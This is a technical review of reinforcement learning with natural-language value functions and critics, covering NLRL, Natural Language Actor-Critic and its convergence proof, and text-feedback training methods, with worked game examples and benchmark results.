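Feng and colleagues object that averaging the returns discards almost everything that happened in the games. They think this is why a policy trained with policy gradients can improve only after it happens to produce a good sample.

They cite three observations in support. Reinforcement learning fails with some smaller models. Models seem to learn to reflect on their answers from their original training on text, not from reinforcement learning. And agents that act over many steps can end up with worse written reasoning than they started with. On this account, reinforcement learning needs a model that already produces good actions often enough to reinforce them.

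Part of this complaint applies to policy gradients rather than numeric values in general. A numeric critic can also rate actions the policy has never taken, and a program can pick the highest-rated one. This works less well when the actions are sentences, because there are too many to list.

*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) makes a different argument against the usual critic, which computes a number in a single pass through a network of fixed depth. For some families of problems, computing the value is as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time, so a single pass may not be enough. This argument supports letting a critic reason before it gives a number, but doesn't justify dropping the number.

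### Summaries in place of averages and sums

In symbols, the language value function is

$$V^L_\pi(s_t) = D_L\left(\text{episodes that } \pi \text{ could produce from } s_t\right)$$

Here $D_L$ stands for anything that turns a distribution of episodes into text. Many different texts can accurately describe the same episodes, so this definition allows more than one correct value, whereas an expected return is a single number, even if nobody knows it.

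Two operators, both of them prompts to a language model, produce the estimates. $G_1$ summarises several episodes or evaluations, where the numeric method would take their mean. $G_2$ merges a description of one step with the existing text about the next position, where the numeric method would add the reward to the next value. With $K$ sampled steps, the numeric temporal-difference estimate and its text counterpart are

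$$V(s_t) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{n=1}^{K}\left[r^n + \gamma V(s^n_{t+1})\right] \qquad V^L(s_t) \approx G_1\left(\left\{G_2\left(d^n, V^L(s^n_{t+1})\right)\right\}_{n=1}^{K}\right)$$

where $d^n$ describes the action, the reward and the new position in sample $n$.

| Operation | With numbers | With text |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo estimate | Average the returns of $K$ episodes | $G_1$ summarises $K$ episodes |
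| One-step estimate | Add the reward to the discounted next value | $G_2$ merges the step with the text about the next position |
| Discounting | Multiply by $\gamma$ | The summary leaves out distant details |
| Training the critic | Reduce the squared error | Imitate the summary word by word |
| Improving the policy | Favour actions with higher values | A language model reads the evaluations and picks an action, and the policy imitates its reasoning and choice |

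In the 2024 version, Feng and colleagues described these equations as analogies because language has no operation for taking an average. They left a rigorous theory for later, and the 2025 revision still lists it as future work.

### One position through the loop

For noughts and crosses, Feng and colleagues used three models from Meta's Llama 3.1 family. One model with 8 billion parameters is the policy, and another of the same size is the value function. A model with 70 billion parameters writes the summaries and picks the improved moves. The published transcripts include this position, with noughts to move and numbers on the free squares:

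```
O | X | 3
4 | O | 6
7 | X | 9
```

Square 9 wins at once. Every other free square also wins with correct play, because it creates at least two threats and crosses can block only one.

Each round of training has five steps:

1. The policy plays 512 games. From each of its moves in them, it plays five further games to the end.
2. The large model reads the games that followed a move and writes about the chance of winning, the threats and the possible strategies. It adds a number from −1 (crosses ahead) to 1 (noughts ahead). Its prompt forbids it to use its own judgement of the position.
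3. The value model learns to write the same evaluation from the board and the move alone.
4. The policy suggests ten moves for a position, including repeats. The value model evaluates each distinct move, and the large model reads the evaluations and picks one move, with reasons.
5. The policy learns to reproduce the reasons and the move.

Early in training, the policy suggested 3, 4, 7 and 9 in this position. The value model gave all four a score of 0.9, but its texts repeatedly misplaced the crosses. Its evaluation of square 4, for example, put them on 3 and 6. Its evaluation of square 9 included the fact that noughts could win there, but also described the move as preparation for a later win on 3 or 7. The large model rated the four moves about equal and chose 7, on the grounds that it would prepare a win on 9.

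Choosing 7 only delays the win by a move, and a good numeric critic without discounting might also have rated all four moves equally. The false descriptions are more worrying because the large model had instructions to rely on the evaluations alone, so it could not correct them. The policy then trained on the large model's reasoning.

By the end of training, the value model gave square 9 a score of 1, with the correct explanation that playing there wins immediately. But by then the policy suggested only square 9, so the large model had no other moves to choose from. The policy had learned the winning move, though the transcript does not show whether the better evaluation was the cause.

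The words in an evaluation can change the decision, even though each evaluation includes a score and a program could have simply picked the highest one. In a transcript from FrozenLake, a game of crossing slippery ice without falling into a hole, the scores were −0.4 for moving left and −0.5 for moving up or right. The large model chose up because the texts recommended it as a way towards the goal. The model also misidentified the player's position as the bottom right corner, when the player was in the bottom left.

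NLRL considers only moves that the policy suggests, which weakens the argument about lucky samples. Feng and colleagues added this restriction because the value model gave unfounded evaluations of moves that were not in its training data. NLRL therefore also can't learn a good move until the policy samples it. One appearance among ten suggestions may be enough, though, because the policy is then trained directly to imitate the chosen move.

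### What the text operations lose

Unlike an average, which weights every game equally, a written summary can overemphasize one dramatic game. Adding games shrinks an average's standard error in a known way but may make a summary worse. In the 2024 experiments on FrozenLake, Feng and colleagues found that the many possible continuations distracted GPT-4, so they had to prescribe five headings for its evaluations, such as immediate risk and safest path.

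A summary may also answer a different question. In another 2024 experiment, an agent moves around a grid of four by four squares, pays 1 for every step, and stops when it reaches either of two opposite corners. Feng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to evaluate an agent that moves at random. From one of the other two corners, such an agent needs 22 steps on average. The Bellman equation confirms the value of −22, since two of the four moves run into a wall and the other two lead to squares worth −20:

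$$-1 + \tfrac{1}{4}\left(-22 - 22 - 20 - 20\right) = -22$$

GPT-4 instead described the shortest path, and gave its total reward as −2 although the path takes three steps. Feng and colleagues regard the switch to the best path as evidence that GPT-4 can improve a policy while evaluating it, and after four rounds GPT-4 had named a best move for every square. But a description of the best path does not predict how the random agent will fare. Feng and colleagues also report that four rounds were far more efficient than the conventional method, but on this grid, ordinary numeric updates that start from zero already identify a best move for every square after three rounds.

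Merging texts about successive positions is difficult because a sentence that is true of a later position may be false of the current one. This happened in a transcript from the 2025 experiments with Breakthrough, a board game in which each side tries to get a pawn to the far row. Pawns move one square forward, straight or diagonally, but capture only diagonally. Feng and colleagues gave the large model two possible continuations, with an evaluation of the position each would lead to. One evaluation recommended advancing a white pawn from d3 to d4, which was legal because Black's pawn had left d4 by then. The large model copied this recommendation into its evaluation of the current position, where the black pawn was still on d4 and blocked the move. A numerical value can be discounted and passed back one step without this problem because it doesn't refer to particular squares.

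The change in the training loss matters as well. Instead of the squared error, the value model in NLRL reduces

$$-\sum_i \log p(w_i \mid s, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

where $w_1, w_2, \dots$ are the tokens of the large model's summary. Suppose that this model calls a position winning in seven summaries out of ten and losing in the other three. If winning counts as 1 and losing as 0, the squared error is smallest for an estimate of 0.7. The text loss is smallest when the value model writes "winning" 70 per cent of the time and "losing" 30 per cent. Any one evaluation then contains a definite verdict, and the uncertainty appears only in a large sample of them.

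This loss also rewards the model for copying the summary's wording, whether or not it is true. A Breakthrough evaluation can run to 512 tokens, and the verdict takes up only a few of them. The model is trained to reproduce the rest too, including any illegal moves in the summary. In one transcript, the trained value model recommends a winning capture because of "the look-ahead variations", although it had received only the board. It had picked up the phrase from the summaries.

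Finally, repeated numeric updates converge. If two sets of estimates differ by at most $\delta$, one exact Bellman backup leaves them at most $\gamma\delta$ apart, because the rewards cancel and averaging cannot widen the gap. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 backups reduce any initial difference to less than 1 per cent of its size. Nobody has shown that $G_1$ and $G_2$ bring texts closer together in this way. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a different text backup and proved that it converges under strong assumptions.

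Feng and colleagues (2024) used FrozenLake's own reward to measure the average value of GPT-4's policy in the game. The value started at 0.062 and was 0.217, 0.326, 0.261 and 0.327 after each of four rounds, while the best possible policy has a value of 0.555. With exact numeric values, a round of policy improvement never lowers the value, so the drop in the third round shows that some evaluations or decisions were wrong. They traced the shortfall to false statements that accumulated from one update to the next.

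### Results in four games

The 2025 revision tests NLRL on mazes, Breakthrough, noughts and crosses, and FrozenLake. In the maze experiment, Feng and colleagues used GPT-4o mini for every role, without any training. For each possible move, a random policy explored a few steps ahead several times, and the model combined the results into an evaluation. The table gives the average reward from 30 starting positions with three random seeds each. Rewards closer to zero are better.

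| Method | Double T maze | Medium maze |
|---|---|---|
| Model picks a move directly | −27.29 ± 4.43 | −27.05 ± 5.27 |
| Text values without look-ahead | −18.33 ± 6.11 | −33.57 ± 14.41 |
| 1 variation, 3 steps ahead | −17.85 ± 3.68 | −20.85 ± 7.59 |
| 4 variations, 1 step ahead | −17.48 ± 4.53 | −12.65 ± 4.72 |
| 4 variations, 3 steps ahead | −12.74 ± 4.47 | −15.09 ± 4.44 |
| 8 variations, 3 steps ahead | −11.19 ± 2.86 | −12.23 ± 4.49 |

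Text values without look-ahead helped in one maze and seem to have hurt in the other, though results there varied widely. With look-ahead, results improved in both. A published example suggests why. The agent stood with a wall directly below it, and the model without look-ahead mentioned the wall but still recommended moving down. With look-ahead, the model correctly predicted that the move would fail, but it still called the move promising and estimated that the goal was within two further steps, when at least four remained.

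The maze results show that exploring ahead is useful, but they don't show that text is the best way to record what the exploration finds. To show that, Feng and colleagues would have needed to compare their method with a version that averaged numeric scores over the same explored paths.

The Breakthrough experiment comes closest to a direct test of a text value function. Feng and colleagues chose a five-by-five version of the game because language models have little knowledge of it. The evaluations had to describe play by a strong policy, Monte Carlo tree search, which selects moves by simulating many continuations. For each training position, this policy played up to four different continuations, each four moves long. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model summarised them, and the 8-billion-parameter model learned to write the summaries from the board alone.

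Feng and colleagues checked which side each text named as ahead in 3,000 test positions. A side counted as ahead if its win rate in simulated games exceeded a threshold. The best of three prompted models, which included GPT-4o and the untrained versions of both Llama models, was right 61 per cent of the time, against 50 for guessing. The trained model exceeded 85 per cent, beating the larger model that wrote its training texts. This is good evidence that the gain came from the games and not from the larger model's prior knowledge. Accuracy also rose as the number of training positions grew from 400 to 45,000. Looking eight moves ahead instead of four improved results on training positions but made them slightly worse on new positions.

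This score covers only the verdict, and only in texts from which a program could extract one. A numeric critic or a simple classifier could give the same verdict, so any advantage of text must come from the tactics, threats and suggested moves that accompany it. Feng and colleagues did not score those, so the summary with the illegal pawn move would count as correct if White was ahead. A program that checks moves against the rules could at least have counted the illegal suggestions.

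Feng and colleagues tested whether the evaluations improved play in noughts and crosses. Against an opponent that moved at random, the policy's win rate rose from about 0.4 to 0.9. It outperformed prompted models, including GPT-4o, and a Llama model of the same size trained with PPO. But the comparison with PPO changes several things at once. PPO learned from 512 games per round, while NLRL also played five further games from each move and used a much larger model to write its training texts. To keep NLRL stable, the researchers trained the value model on the evaluations of the last three rounds together, because it otherwise quickly lost what it had learned about positions from earlier rounds.

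They then applied the same setup to FrozenLake with few changes and compared it with RAGEN, a system that trains a language model's reasoning and actions with ordinary reinforcement learning. NLRL learned faster and more steadily, whether or not the ice was slippery. RAGEN's written reasoning shrank to remarks such as "Up may lead to the hole or the target", while the NLRL policy kept comparing options at length.

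Feng and colleagues present this as a benefit of text values, but the NLRL policy trains on long explanations written by a larger model, so it would write at length even if those explanations were poor. In their example, the policy treats a score of +5 as meaning that the player is one square closer to the goal, but on the evaluation prompt's scale, 5 means that the player has reached it. The prompt also tells the model to score positions by their distance from the goal. This gives NLRL a useful hint about the task, but it also means that the score is not a prediction of the return.

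### Cost and scope

In an appendix, Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested NLRL mainly on small problems with situations that are easy to describe in words and a limited set of actions. Continuous control, such as moving a robot arm, remains largely unexplored. Calls to large language models also make NLRL much slower than traditional reinforcement learning with small networks.

Hong and colleagues tried NLRL on less game-like tasks as a baseline for their own method. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, NLRL won 25.8 per cent of games of twenty questions, against 18.4 per cent for GRPO, but scored 0.25 against GRPO's 0.32 on simulated customer service for a shop. With a 32-billion-parameter model, NLRL again did better than GRPO on twenty questions (31.8 against 25.6 per cent) and worse in the shop (0.44 against 0.49). It also used about five times as many sampled episodes per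 training step as their method. Hong and colleagues attribute NLRL's difficulties to having to fit many complete episodes into one prompt, which becomes harder as episodes grow longer.

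## Updating text values one step at a time, and the convergence proof

Natural Language Actor-Critic (NLAC) learns from one step of an episode at a time, so it doesn't have to fit many complete episodes into one prompt. Hong and colleagues published the paper in December 2025 and revised it in February and November 2026. NLAC trains a critic to write a short forecast and corrects it after each observed step, whereas Feng and colleagues had a language model summarise several sampled steps or games together. Hong and colleagues conclude in their convergence proof that repeated updates lead to the best possible policy.

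### A forecast, a critique and a better action

One of their examples comes from τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test. The agent talks to a customer, played by GPT-4.1, and changes orders through calls to a database. It scores 1 at the end if the database entries are correct and it has broken none of the shop's rules, and 0 otherwise. In the example, the agent is about to submit one change to an order that will then need another. The critic predicts that the second change will fail and identifies the rule that forbids it, which a final score of 0 would not do. It recommends making all the changes in a single call.

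NLAC has four parts. Hong and colleagues implement all of them with one language model and different prompts:

1. The *language successor model*, written $M^\pi(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$, reads the conversation so far and a proposed action. It writes a short description of one future that could follow under the policy $\pi$, including the final reward.
2. The *language Bellman backup* produces a better-informed description for the successor model to imitate. It takes the reply that the environment really gave, adds a forecast of what could happen from there, and merges the two.
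3. The *language evaluator* reads one or more of the successor model's descriptions and writes a critique of the action.
4. The *refinement policy* reads the critique and proposes a better action.

In symbols, the backup draws a forecast $d_{t+1}$ for the next position and merges it with the observed step:

$$d_{t+1} \sim M^\pi(\cdot \mid s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}), \qquad d_t = B\left(r_t, s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}, d_{t+1}\right)$$

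Here $B$ is the merging prompt, and $d_t$ is the text that the successor model learns to write for step $t$.

Suppose the agent submits the first change at step 5 and the second at step 8, where the database returns an error. The backup at step 8 contains the real error message, so the critic learns to forecast failure there. The observed reply at step 7 is an ordinary message from the customer, but the forecast that follows it now includes the error. The warning moves back one step per round, as a number does in an ordinary Bellman backup, so after a few more rounds the forecast at step 5 includes it too. At every step, the target contains only one observed reply, and the rest is the model's own forecast.

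NLAC uses sampling where a numeric backup would take an average. The idea comes from distributional reinforcement learning, in which a critic predicts the whole range of returns instead of their mean. If an action leads to success 70 per cent of the time, about 70 per cent of the forecasts should describe a success.

The evaluator can then weigh several forecasts against each other, but in the experiments it used only one. Hong and colleagues found one sufficient, though they expect less predictable environments to need more. With one forecast, the critique of this action would be based on a predicted failure 30 per cent of the time. If the evaluator read five forecasts and followed the majority, that would fall to 16 per cent.

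Training reduces two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\mathcal{B}_L M_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t) \,\|\, M_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)\right) \qquad \mathcal{L}_2 = -\log \pi_\theta(a^r_t \mid s_t)$$

The first loss trains the successor model to imitate the merged descriptions that the backup $\mathcal{B}_L$ produces. Those descriptions come from $\bar\theta$, a copy of the model's parameters that moves 0.5 per cent of the way towards the current parameters $\theta$ at each update. Hong and colleagues use this slow copy because a model trained on its own fresh output can degenerate. The second loss trains the policy to imitate the refined action $a^r_t$ without being given the critique. Neither loss rewards the critic for useful advice. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) instead adjusts a critic through its effect on the policy's learning.

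Since the critic needs only single steps, NLAC can reuse steps from earlier versions of the policy. It samples steps with a high critic loss more often, because Hong and colleagues expect that the agent acted badly in them. Many actions in a failed conversation are still good, and training on them again would teach the policy little.

### What the critic actually writes

Hong and colleagues merged the evaluator with the successor model, because a separate evaluator is unnecessary when each action has only one forecast. The resulting critic writes a few sentences under the heading "Future" and then "Yes" or "No" under "Optimality". After a "No", it adds one sentence on how to improve the action.

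The prompt asks for a forecast that extends to success or failure, and an observer can compare it with the rest of the conversation. The verdict on whether an action was optimal is harder to check because it depends on what the alternatives would have achieved. A tester would have to replay the conversation with other actions, which training doesn't do. The critic learns the verdict from the same model, which gives it after reading one more reply and, at the end of the conversation, the final score.

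Some forecasts are also too vague to check. In one published example, an agent playing twenty questions has to identify a raisin. It has established that the object is a fruit, not red, and common in salads, and it plans to ask whether the object is green. The critic predicts that the agent will work through the colours and that size or taste might matter more, but it doesn't predict whether the agent will find the object. Its advice to try other characteristics is still reasonable, and the refined question asks about fruit salad.

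Hong and colleagues add another step for models that reason at length before answering. The model that writes the target has seen the next reply or the final score, and its reasoning often refers to them. They therefore prompt it to rewrite the reasoning as if it had inferred these facts from the conversation so far, and they train the critic on the rewritten version. The critic's forecasts are still tied to real replies and scores, but it learns to give reasons that were reconstructed by a model that already knew more. Those reasons may not be ones that would have led anyone to the forecast.

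### The proof, line by line

A program can't multiply a text by $\gamma$, so Hong and colleagues carry out the proof on the vectors of numbers inside the model from which the text comes. They write $\Phi^\pi(s,a)$ for the vector behind the texts about action $a$ in state $s$. A function $f_M$ decodes it into a distribution of forecasts, and a function $f_Q$ decodes it into a critique:

$$M^\pi(\cdot \mid s,a) = f_M\left(\Phi^\pi(s,a)\right) \qquad Q^\pi_L(s,a) = f_Q\left(\Phi^\pi(s,a)\right)$$

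The proof then needs two assumptions about these vectors, which the February 2026 revision numbers A.1 and A.2. A.1 holds that the reward is a weighted sum of some features $\phi(s)$ of the state, with fixed weights $w$:

$$r(s,a) = \phi(s) \cdot w$$

A.2 holds that merging texts has the same effect as adding vectors:

$$\mathcal{B}_L M^\pi(\cdot \mid s,a) = f_M\left(\phi(s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi^\pi(s',a')\right]\right)$$

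where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action.

Suppose a conversation has two positions left. The first feature records that the customer has just confirmed the changes, and the second that the order is complete and correct. Only the correct order earns a reward, so $w = (0, 1)$. The customer confirms now, which gives the features (1, 0), and the order is correct at the next position, which gives (0, 1) and ends the conversation. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the vector for the current position is the discounted sum (1, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 1) = (1, 0.9). Researchers call these discounted counts of current and future features *successor features*. Multiplying the vector by $w$ gives 0.9, the discounted return.

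The proof has six steps:

1. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the operation inside the brackets of A.2, and apply it to two different sets of vectors, $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$. The gap between them shrinks as it does in a numeric backup:

$$\|\mathcal{T}\Phi_1 - \mathcal{T}\Phi_2\|_\infty \le \gamma\, \|\Phi_1 - \Phi_2\|_\infty$$

   where the norm is the largest difference in any component for any state and action.

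2. An operation that shrinks every gap in this way has exactly one fixed point, by a theorem of Stefan Banach. By A.2, Hong and colleagues conclude, training reaches it, and the vectors there are the successor features.
3. By A.1, multiplying the successor features by $w$ gives the true value, $Q^\pi(s,a) = \Phi^\pi(s,a) \cdot w$.
4. The critique is $f_Q(\Phi^\pi(s,a))$. Reversing the decoder recovers the vector, so the function $g(Q_L) = f_Q^{-1}(Q_L) \cdot w$ turns a critique into the true value. Hong and colleagues call $g$ monotonic, meaning that a better critique always corresponds to a higher value.
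5. The refinement policy, by definition, produces an action whose critique is at least as good as that of the original. Since $g$ is monotonic, its true value is at least as high.
6. The policy learns to imitate the refined actions and so never gets worse. With finitely many states and actions, Hong and colleagues conclude, repeating the process must end at the optimal policy.

The algebra in steps 1 and 3 is correct and standard in numeric reinforcement learning. The problems are in the assumptions and in the steps that convert vectors to texts and back.

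### Do texts add up like vectors?

A.1 is easy to satisfy on its own, because the reward could be one of the features. Some evidence also suggests that models represent success in this form. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of a model's internal numbers that researchers fit to predict something else. *Right Makes Might* (2026) cites work by Guo and colleagues in which such a probe predicted reward nearly as well as a full reward model. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) fits probes at every step of an agent's work to separate successes from failures. These findings concern what a program can read from a vector at one moment, while A.2 concerns how the vectors at successive moments are related.

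Hong and colleagues concede that A.2 may look strong, but argue that the backup prompt already combines the next observation with the forecast. They say A.2 adds only that this combination is a discounted sum inside the model, but that is a lot to assume.

The paper describes a backup that discounts the future by giving more emphasis to the immediate next state, but the published prompt does not mention this emphasis. It instructs the model to combine the observed reply with the predicted future, as far as success or failure. The final outcome is then as prominent in a forecast from step 1 of a conversation as in one from step 8, which suggests a $\gamma$ near 1. If $\gamma$ is exactly 1, the first step of the proof no longer shrinks any gap. This part could be repaired for conversations of limited length, since exact updates would carry the final result back to the start after as many rounds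 as the conversation has steps.

Averages are harder. When two next positions are equally likely, the backup should produce forecasts from each half the time. A.2 requires the decoder to give this same mixture when it receives the average of the two vectors. Ignoring $\phi$ and $\gamma$, suppose one internal number $x$ sets the probability of writing "succeeds" instead of "fails" through the logistic formula, $1/(1+e^{-x})$. A value of 4 gives 98 per cent and a value of −2 gives 12 per cent, so the mixture should describe a success 55 per cent of the time. But the average of 4 and −2 is 1, which decodes to 73 per cent. Some other decoder might give the right mixture, but the proof requires the model to have one that does.

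Step 2 also requires the forecast decoder to give different distributions for different vectors. Training compares texts, so if two vectors produce the same texts, matching the texts perfectly does not determine the vector.

### From the critique back to the value

Reversing $f_Q$ in step 4 requires different vectors to produce different critiques. A weaker condition would be enough for the proof, but two actions with different true values must at least get different critiques. There is little reason to expect this from the deployed critic. Suppose it writes the same critique for two conversations, predicting that the agent will make the change and satisfy the customer and adding "Yes", but the real chances of success are 0.9 and 0.6. Then $g$ would have to turn one text into both numbers. A large sample of critiques might distinguish the conversations, since predicted failures should be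 more common in the second, but the refinement policy reads only one critique.

Even with a perfect decoder, $g$ need not be monotonic. Hong and colleagues' Assumption 4.4 is that the critiques of all the actions in a state can be ordered. They consider this mild because a program can score each critique by how positive it sounds. But as stated, the assumption rules out almost nothing, since alphabetical order would also satisfy it. The proof needs an order that agrees with the true values, and it never establishes one.

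A variant of the shop example shows that $g$ can exist without being monotonic. Suppose the critique of submitting the first change at once is "the customer will be delighted with the quick service, but the shop will refuse the second change", and the critique of asking for all the changes first is "the customer will grumble but get everything". The true values are 0 and 1, respectively. The texts differ, so $g$ exists and maps each to its correct value. But if the delighted customer makes the first critique sound more positive, ranking the critiques by sentiment reverses their order by value, and refinement makes the policy worse. Defining the better critique as the one with the higher true value would make $g$ monotonic, but the refinement policy would then need to recognise true values, which is what the theorem was supposed to provide.

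The refinement step also has a gap, because its definition only requires a critique that is *at least* as good. A refinement policy that always returned the original action would satisfy the definition without ever improving. Ordinary policy iteration avoids this by choosing the best action in every state, and stops only when no better one exists. Hong and colleagues expect refinement to reach the best action as the number of rounds grows without limit, but they used one round. Their prompt also lets the model copy the action if it is marked optimal in the critique, so a mistaken "Yes" can end the search.

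The November 2026 version does not fix these problems. In the introduction, Hong and colleagues now describe the result as depending on an explicit assumption that order is preserved, but the appendix with the proof contains no such assumption and the proof is unchanged. They do now acknowledge that treating refinement as an oracle is a strong assumption. Adding the missing condition on order would make the theorem sounder, but it would also show that the theorem assumes much of what makes critiques trustworthy.

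### An experiment that could test A.2

A test would need a trained critic with open weights and an environment in which the experimenter controls what happens next, such as a scripted shop where items are in stock with known probabilities. The experimenter would choose two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$, in the same state and record the critic's internal vectors for both, as well as for every position that could follow. Because $\phi(s)$ is the same for both actions, it cancels, and a critic that has converged as the theorem describes must satisfy

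$$\Phi(s,a_1) - \Phi(s,a_2) = \gamma\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(s',a') \mid a_1\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(s',a') \mid a_2\right]\right)$$

with the same $\gamma$ for every pair of actions.

A poor fit could mean that A.2 is false or only that training has not converged. To tell which, the experimenter could estimate $\phi(s)$ from other actions in that state, compute the sum in A.2, and replace the model's own vector with the result. If A.2 holds, the model should then produce the same mixture of forecasts that the backup prompt produces. This test would be most informative in states with two very different futures, where the logistic example gives reason to expect a mismatch.

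*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) shows that this kind of intervention is feasible. The study applied sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into simpler components, to Llama 3 70B while the model learned tasks from its prompt. Some components resembled temporal-difference errors and action values, and changing them altered the model's behaviour predictably. So a language model can contain quantities like those in the theorem. It is still unknown whether merging two descriptions adds the vectors behind them.

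The experiment would also need controls, and *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a suitable set for probes. The researchers cut an agent's records after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns and fit probes to the model's internal state at four depths. They keep all attempts at one task in either the training data or the test data, and compare the probes with a baseline that uses only the record's length. Without these controls, a probe might seem to detect coming failure when it is only detecting a hard task or a long conversation.

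### Results on four tests

Hong and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the larger QwQ-32B, which had already learned to reason at length. They tested the models on 500 of the hardest problems in a mathematics collection, games of twenty questions with 500 unseen objects, and 1,000 τ-bench scenarios, half set in a shop and half at an airline. Training included shop scenarios but no airline ones.

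The table gives the results from the December 2025 version, averaged over three runs. Rejection fine-tuning imitates only successful episodes. Soft actor-critic (SAC) uses Bellman backups with a numeric critic.

| Model and method | Mathematics (%) | Twenty questions (%) | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted only | 95.1 | 30.2 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| **7B:** rejection fine-tuning | 52.5 | 12.6 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
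| PPO | 52.3 | 17.2 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| GRPO | 49.8 | 18.4 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| SAC | 48.2 | 9.8 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| NLRL | 62.4 | 25.8 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| NLAC | 60.2 | 26.0 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| **32B:** rejection fine-tuning | 72.5 | 22.0 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| PPO | 71.4 | 24.0 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| GRPO | 70.8 | 25.6 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| SAC | 64.7 | 13.2 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| NLRL | 73.5 | 30.8 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| NLAC | 72.7 | 32.1 | 0.59 | 0.45 |

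Hong and colleagues later revised some of the baselines. For example, GRPO's shop score with the smaller model rose from 0.24 to 0.32, still well below NLAC's.

The shop results are the strongest evidence for the method. With 500 scenarios, one run has a standard error of about 0.02, so leads of at least 0.10 are unlikely to be chance. In the game of twenty questions, NLAC clearly beat the numeric methods, but its lead over NLRL is small enough to be chance. The 32-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4.1 on all three interactive tests, while the smaller model beat it on none of them.

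In the mathematics task, the model submits one solution and the episode ends. The critic has no later steps to forecast, so it predicts only whether the solution is correct, and NLAC amounts to the model checking and revising its own work. NLRL did slightly better than NLAC with both models. With the larger model, NLAC was within two percentage points of rejection fine-tuning, PPO and GRPO. These results fit the claim that forecasting helps in long interactions.

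It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from using text for the value. Among the trained models, SAC did worst or tied for worst in every column, but it lacks both NLAC's written critique and its refinement step. All methods trained for the same number of updates, but that doesn't make their compute equal, because NLAC writes a forecast, a critique and a revised action for its training steps.

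The November 2026 version reports a more direct measure of the critics, *explained variance*, which is the share of the variation in returns that a critic's predictions account for, where 1 is perfect. In two comparisons, the text critic scored 0.33 and 0.26, below a numeric critic's 0.41 and 0.28 but above an untrained critic's 0.18 and 0.14. Training with the language Bellman backup therefore does improve the critic's predictions. If NLAC still trains better policies than a method with the more accurate numeric critic, the likely reason is the advice in its critiques. The convergence theorem assumes that refinement works but does not otherwise cover the quality of that advice.

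Hong and colleagues also found that NLRL's text values were almost always positive, which gives the model little basis for choosing between actions. Because NLAC gives an explicit "Yes" or "No", a developer can easily detect this failure by counting the verdicts. The developer would still need to try the alternative actions to find out whether the "No" verdicts are correct.

### Why every run collapsed

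Repeating the updates leads to the optimal policy in theory, but every training run eventually collapsed to a score of 0. Hong and colleagues stopped training before the decline became noticeable, so the results in the table come from models that would have collapsed with further training.

They attribute the collapse to forgetting. NLAC trains the critic and the policy but only prompts the model to merge forecasts and refine actions. All four tasks share the same parameters, so training gradually makes the model worse at following the merging and refining instructions. The targets then get worse, and the model trains on them. The contraction argument does not cover this case because it requires the same backup in every round, and here the backup changes with the model.

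Hong and colleagues also tried penalties that kept the model's merging and refining close to those of the original model. The penalties prevented the collapse and allowed longer training, but the extra training did not improve final performance much, so the standard method does not include them.

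## How critiques are turned into changes in a model's weights

Natural Language Actor-Critic trains its policy to imitate refined actions without checking that they earn more than the original ones. RL from Text Feedback, Critique-GRPO and GOLF do make this check. A critique can suggest a better answer, but training reinforces the answer only if it earns a good numeric reward. In Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, feedback-conditional policies and Experiential Learning, the text affects the weights more directly, so mistakes in the text can also affect them more easily.

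### Rewarding the second attempt

Users usually want a good answer on the first try, so *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses critiques only during training. The model answers a question $x_0$ with a first attempt $y_0$, and a larger model writes a critique. The question, the attempt and the critique form a new prompt $x_1$, from which the model writes a second attempt $y_1$. Each attempt earns a reward for how well it answers the original question.

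Ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts mostly teaches the model to use critiques. Song and colleagues tried it on Knights and Knaves, puzzles in which the solver works out which characters are lying. With GRPO, accuracy reached 0.636 on the second attempt but was only 0.352 on the first, slightly below the 0.373 that GRPO achieved without critiques.

Their *self-distillation* method instead uses the second attempt to improve the model's response to the original question. The quantity to maximise is the expected reward $J$ of a first attempt. Since the samples come from the prompt with the critique, each one needs a correction:

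$$J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_0)}\left[R(x_0, y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_1)}\left[w\, R(x_0, y_1)\right], \qquad w = \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x_0)}{\pi(y_1 \mid x_1)}$$

The fraction $w$ is an *importance weight*. If an answer is ten times as likely with the critique as without it, each appearance counts for a tenth. The gradient of $J$ then has the usual policy-gradient form, with the weight in front:

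$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_1)}\left[w\, A(y_1)\, \nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x_0)\right]$$

The obvious baseline for the advantage $A$ is the one from GRPO, the mean reward of the $N$ second attempts. But if each of them succeeds with probability $p$, they all earn the same reward with probability

$$p^N + (1-p)^N$$

and every advantage is then 0. With eight attempts, this happens 43 per cent of the time when $p$ is 0.9 and 92 per cent of the time when $p$ is 0.99. The better the critiques work, the less often the model learns from them.

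Song and colleagues avoid this by using the mean reward of the *first* attempts, $b_0$, as the baseline. If two of eight first attempts were correct, $b_0$ is 0.25. A correct second attempt then gets an advantage of +0.75, even if all eight second attempts are correct, and a wrong one gets −0.25. The advantage for a correct second attempt shrinks only as first attempts become more reliable.

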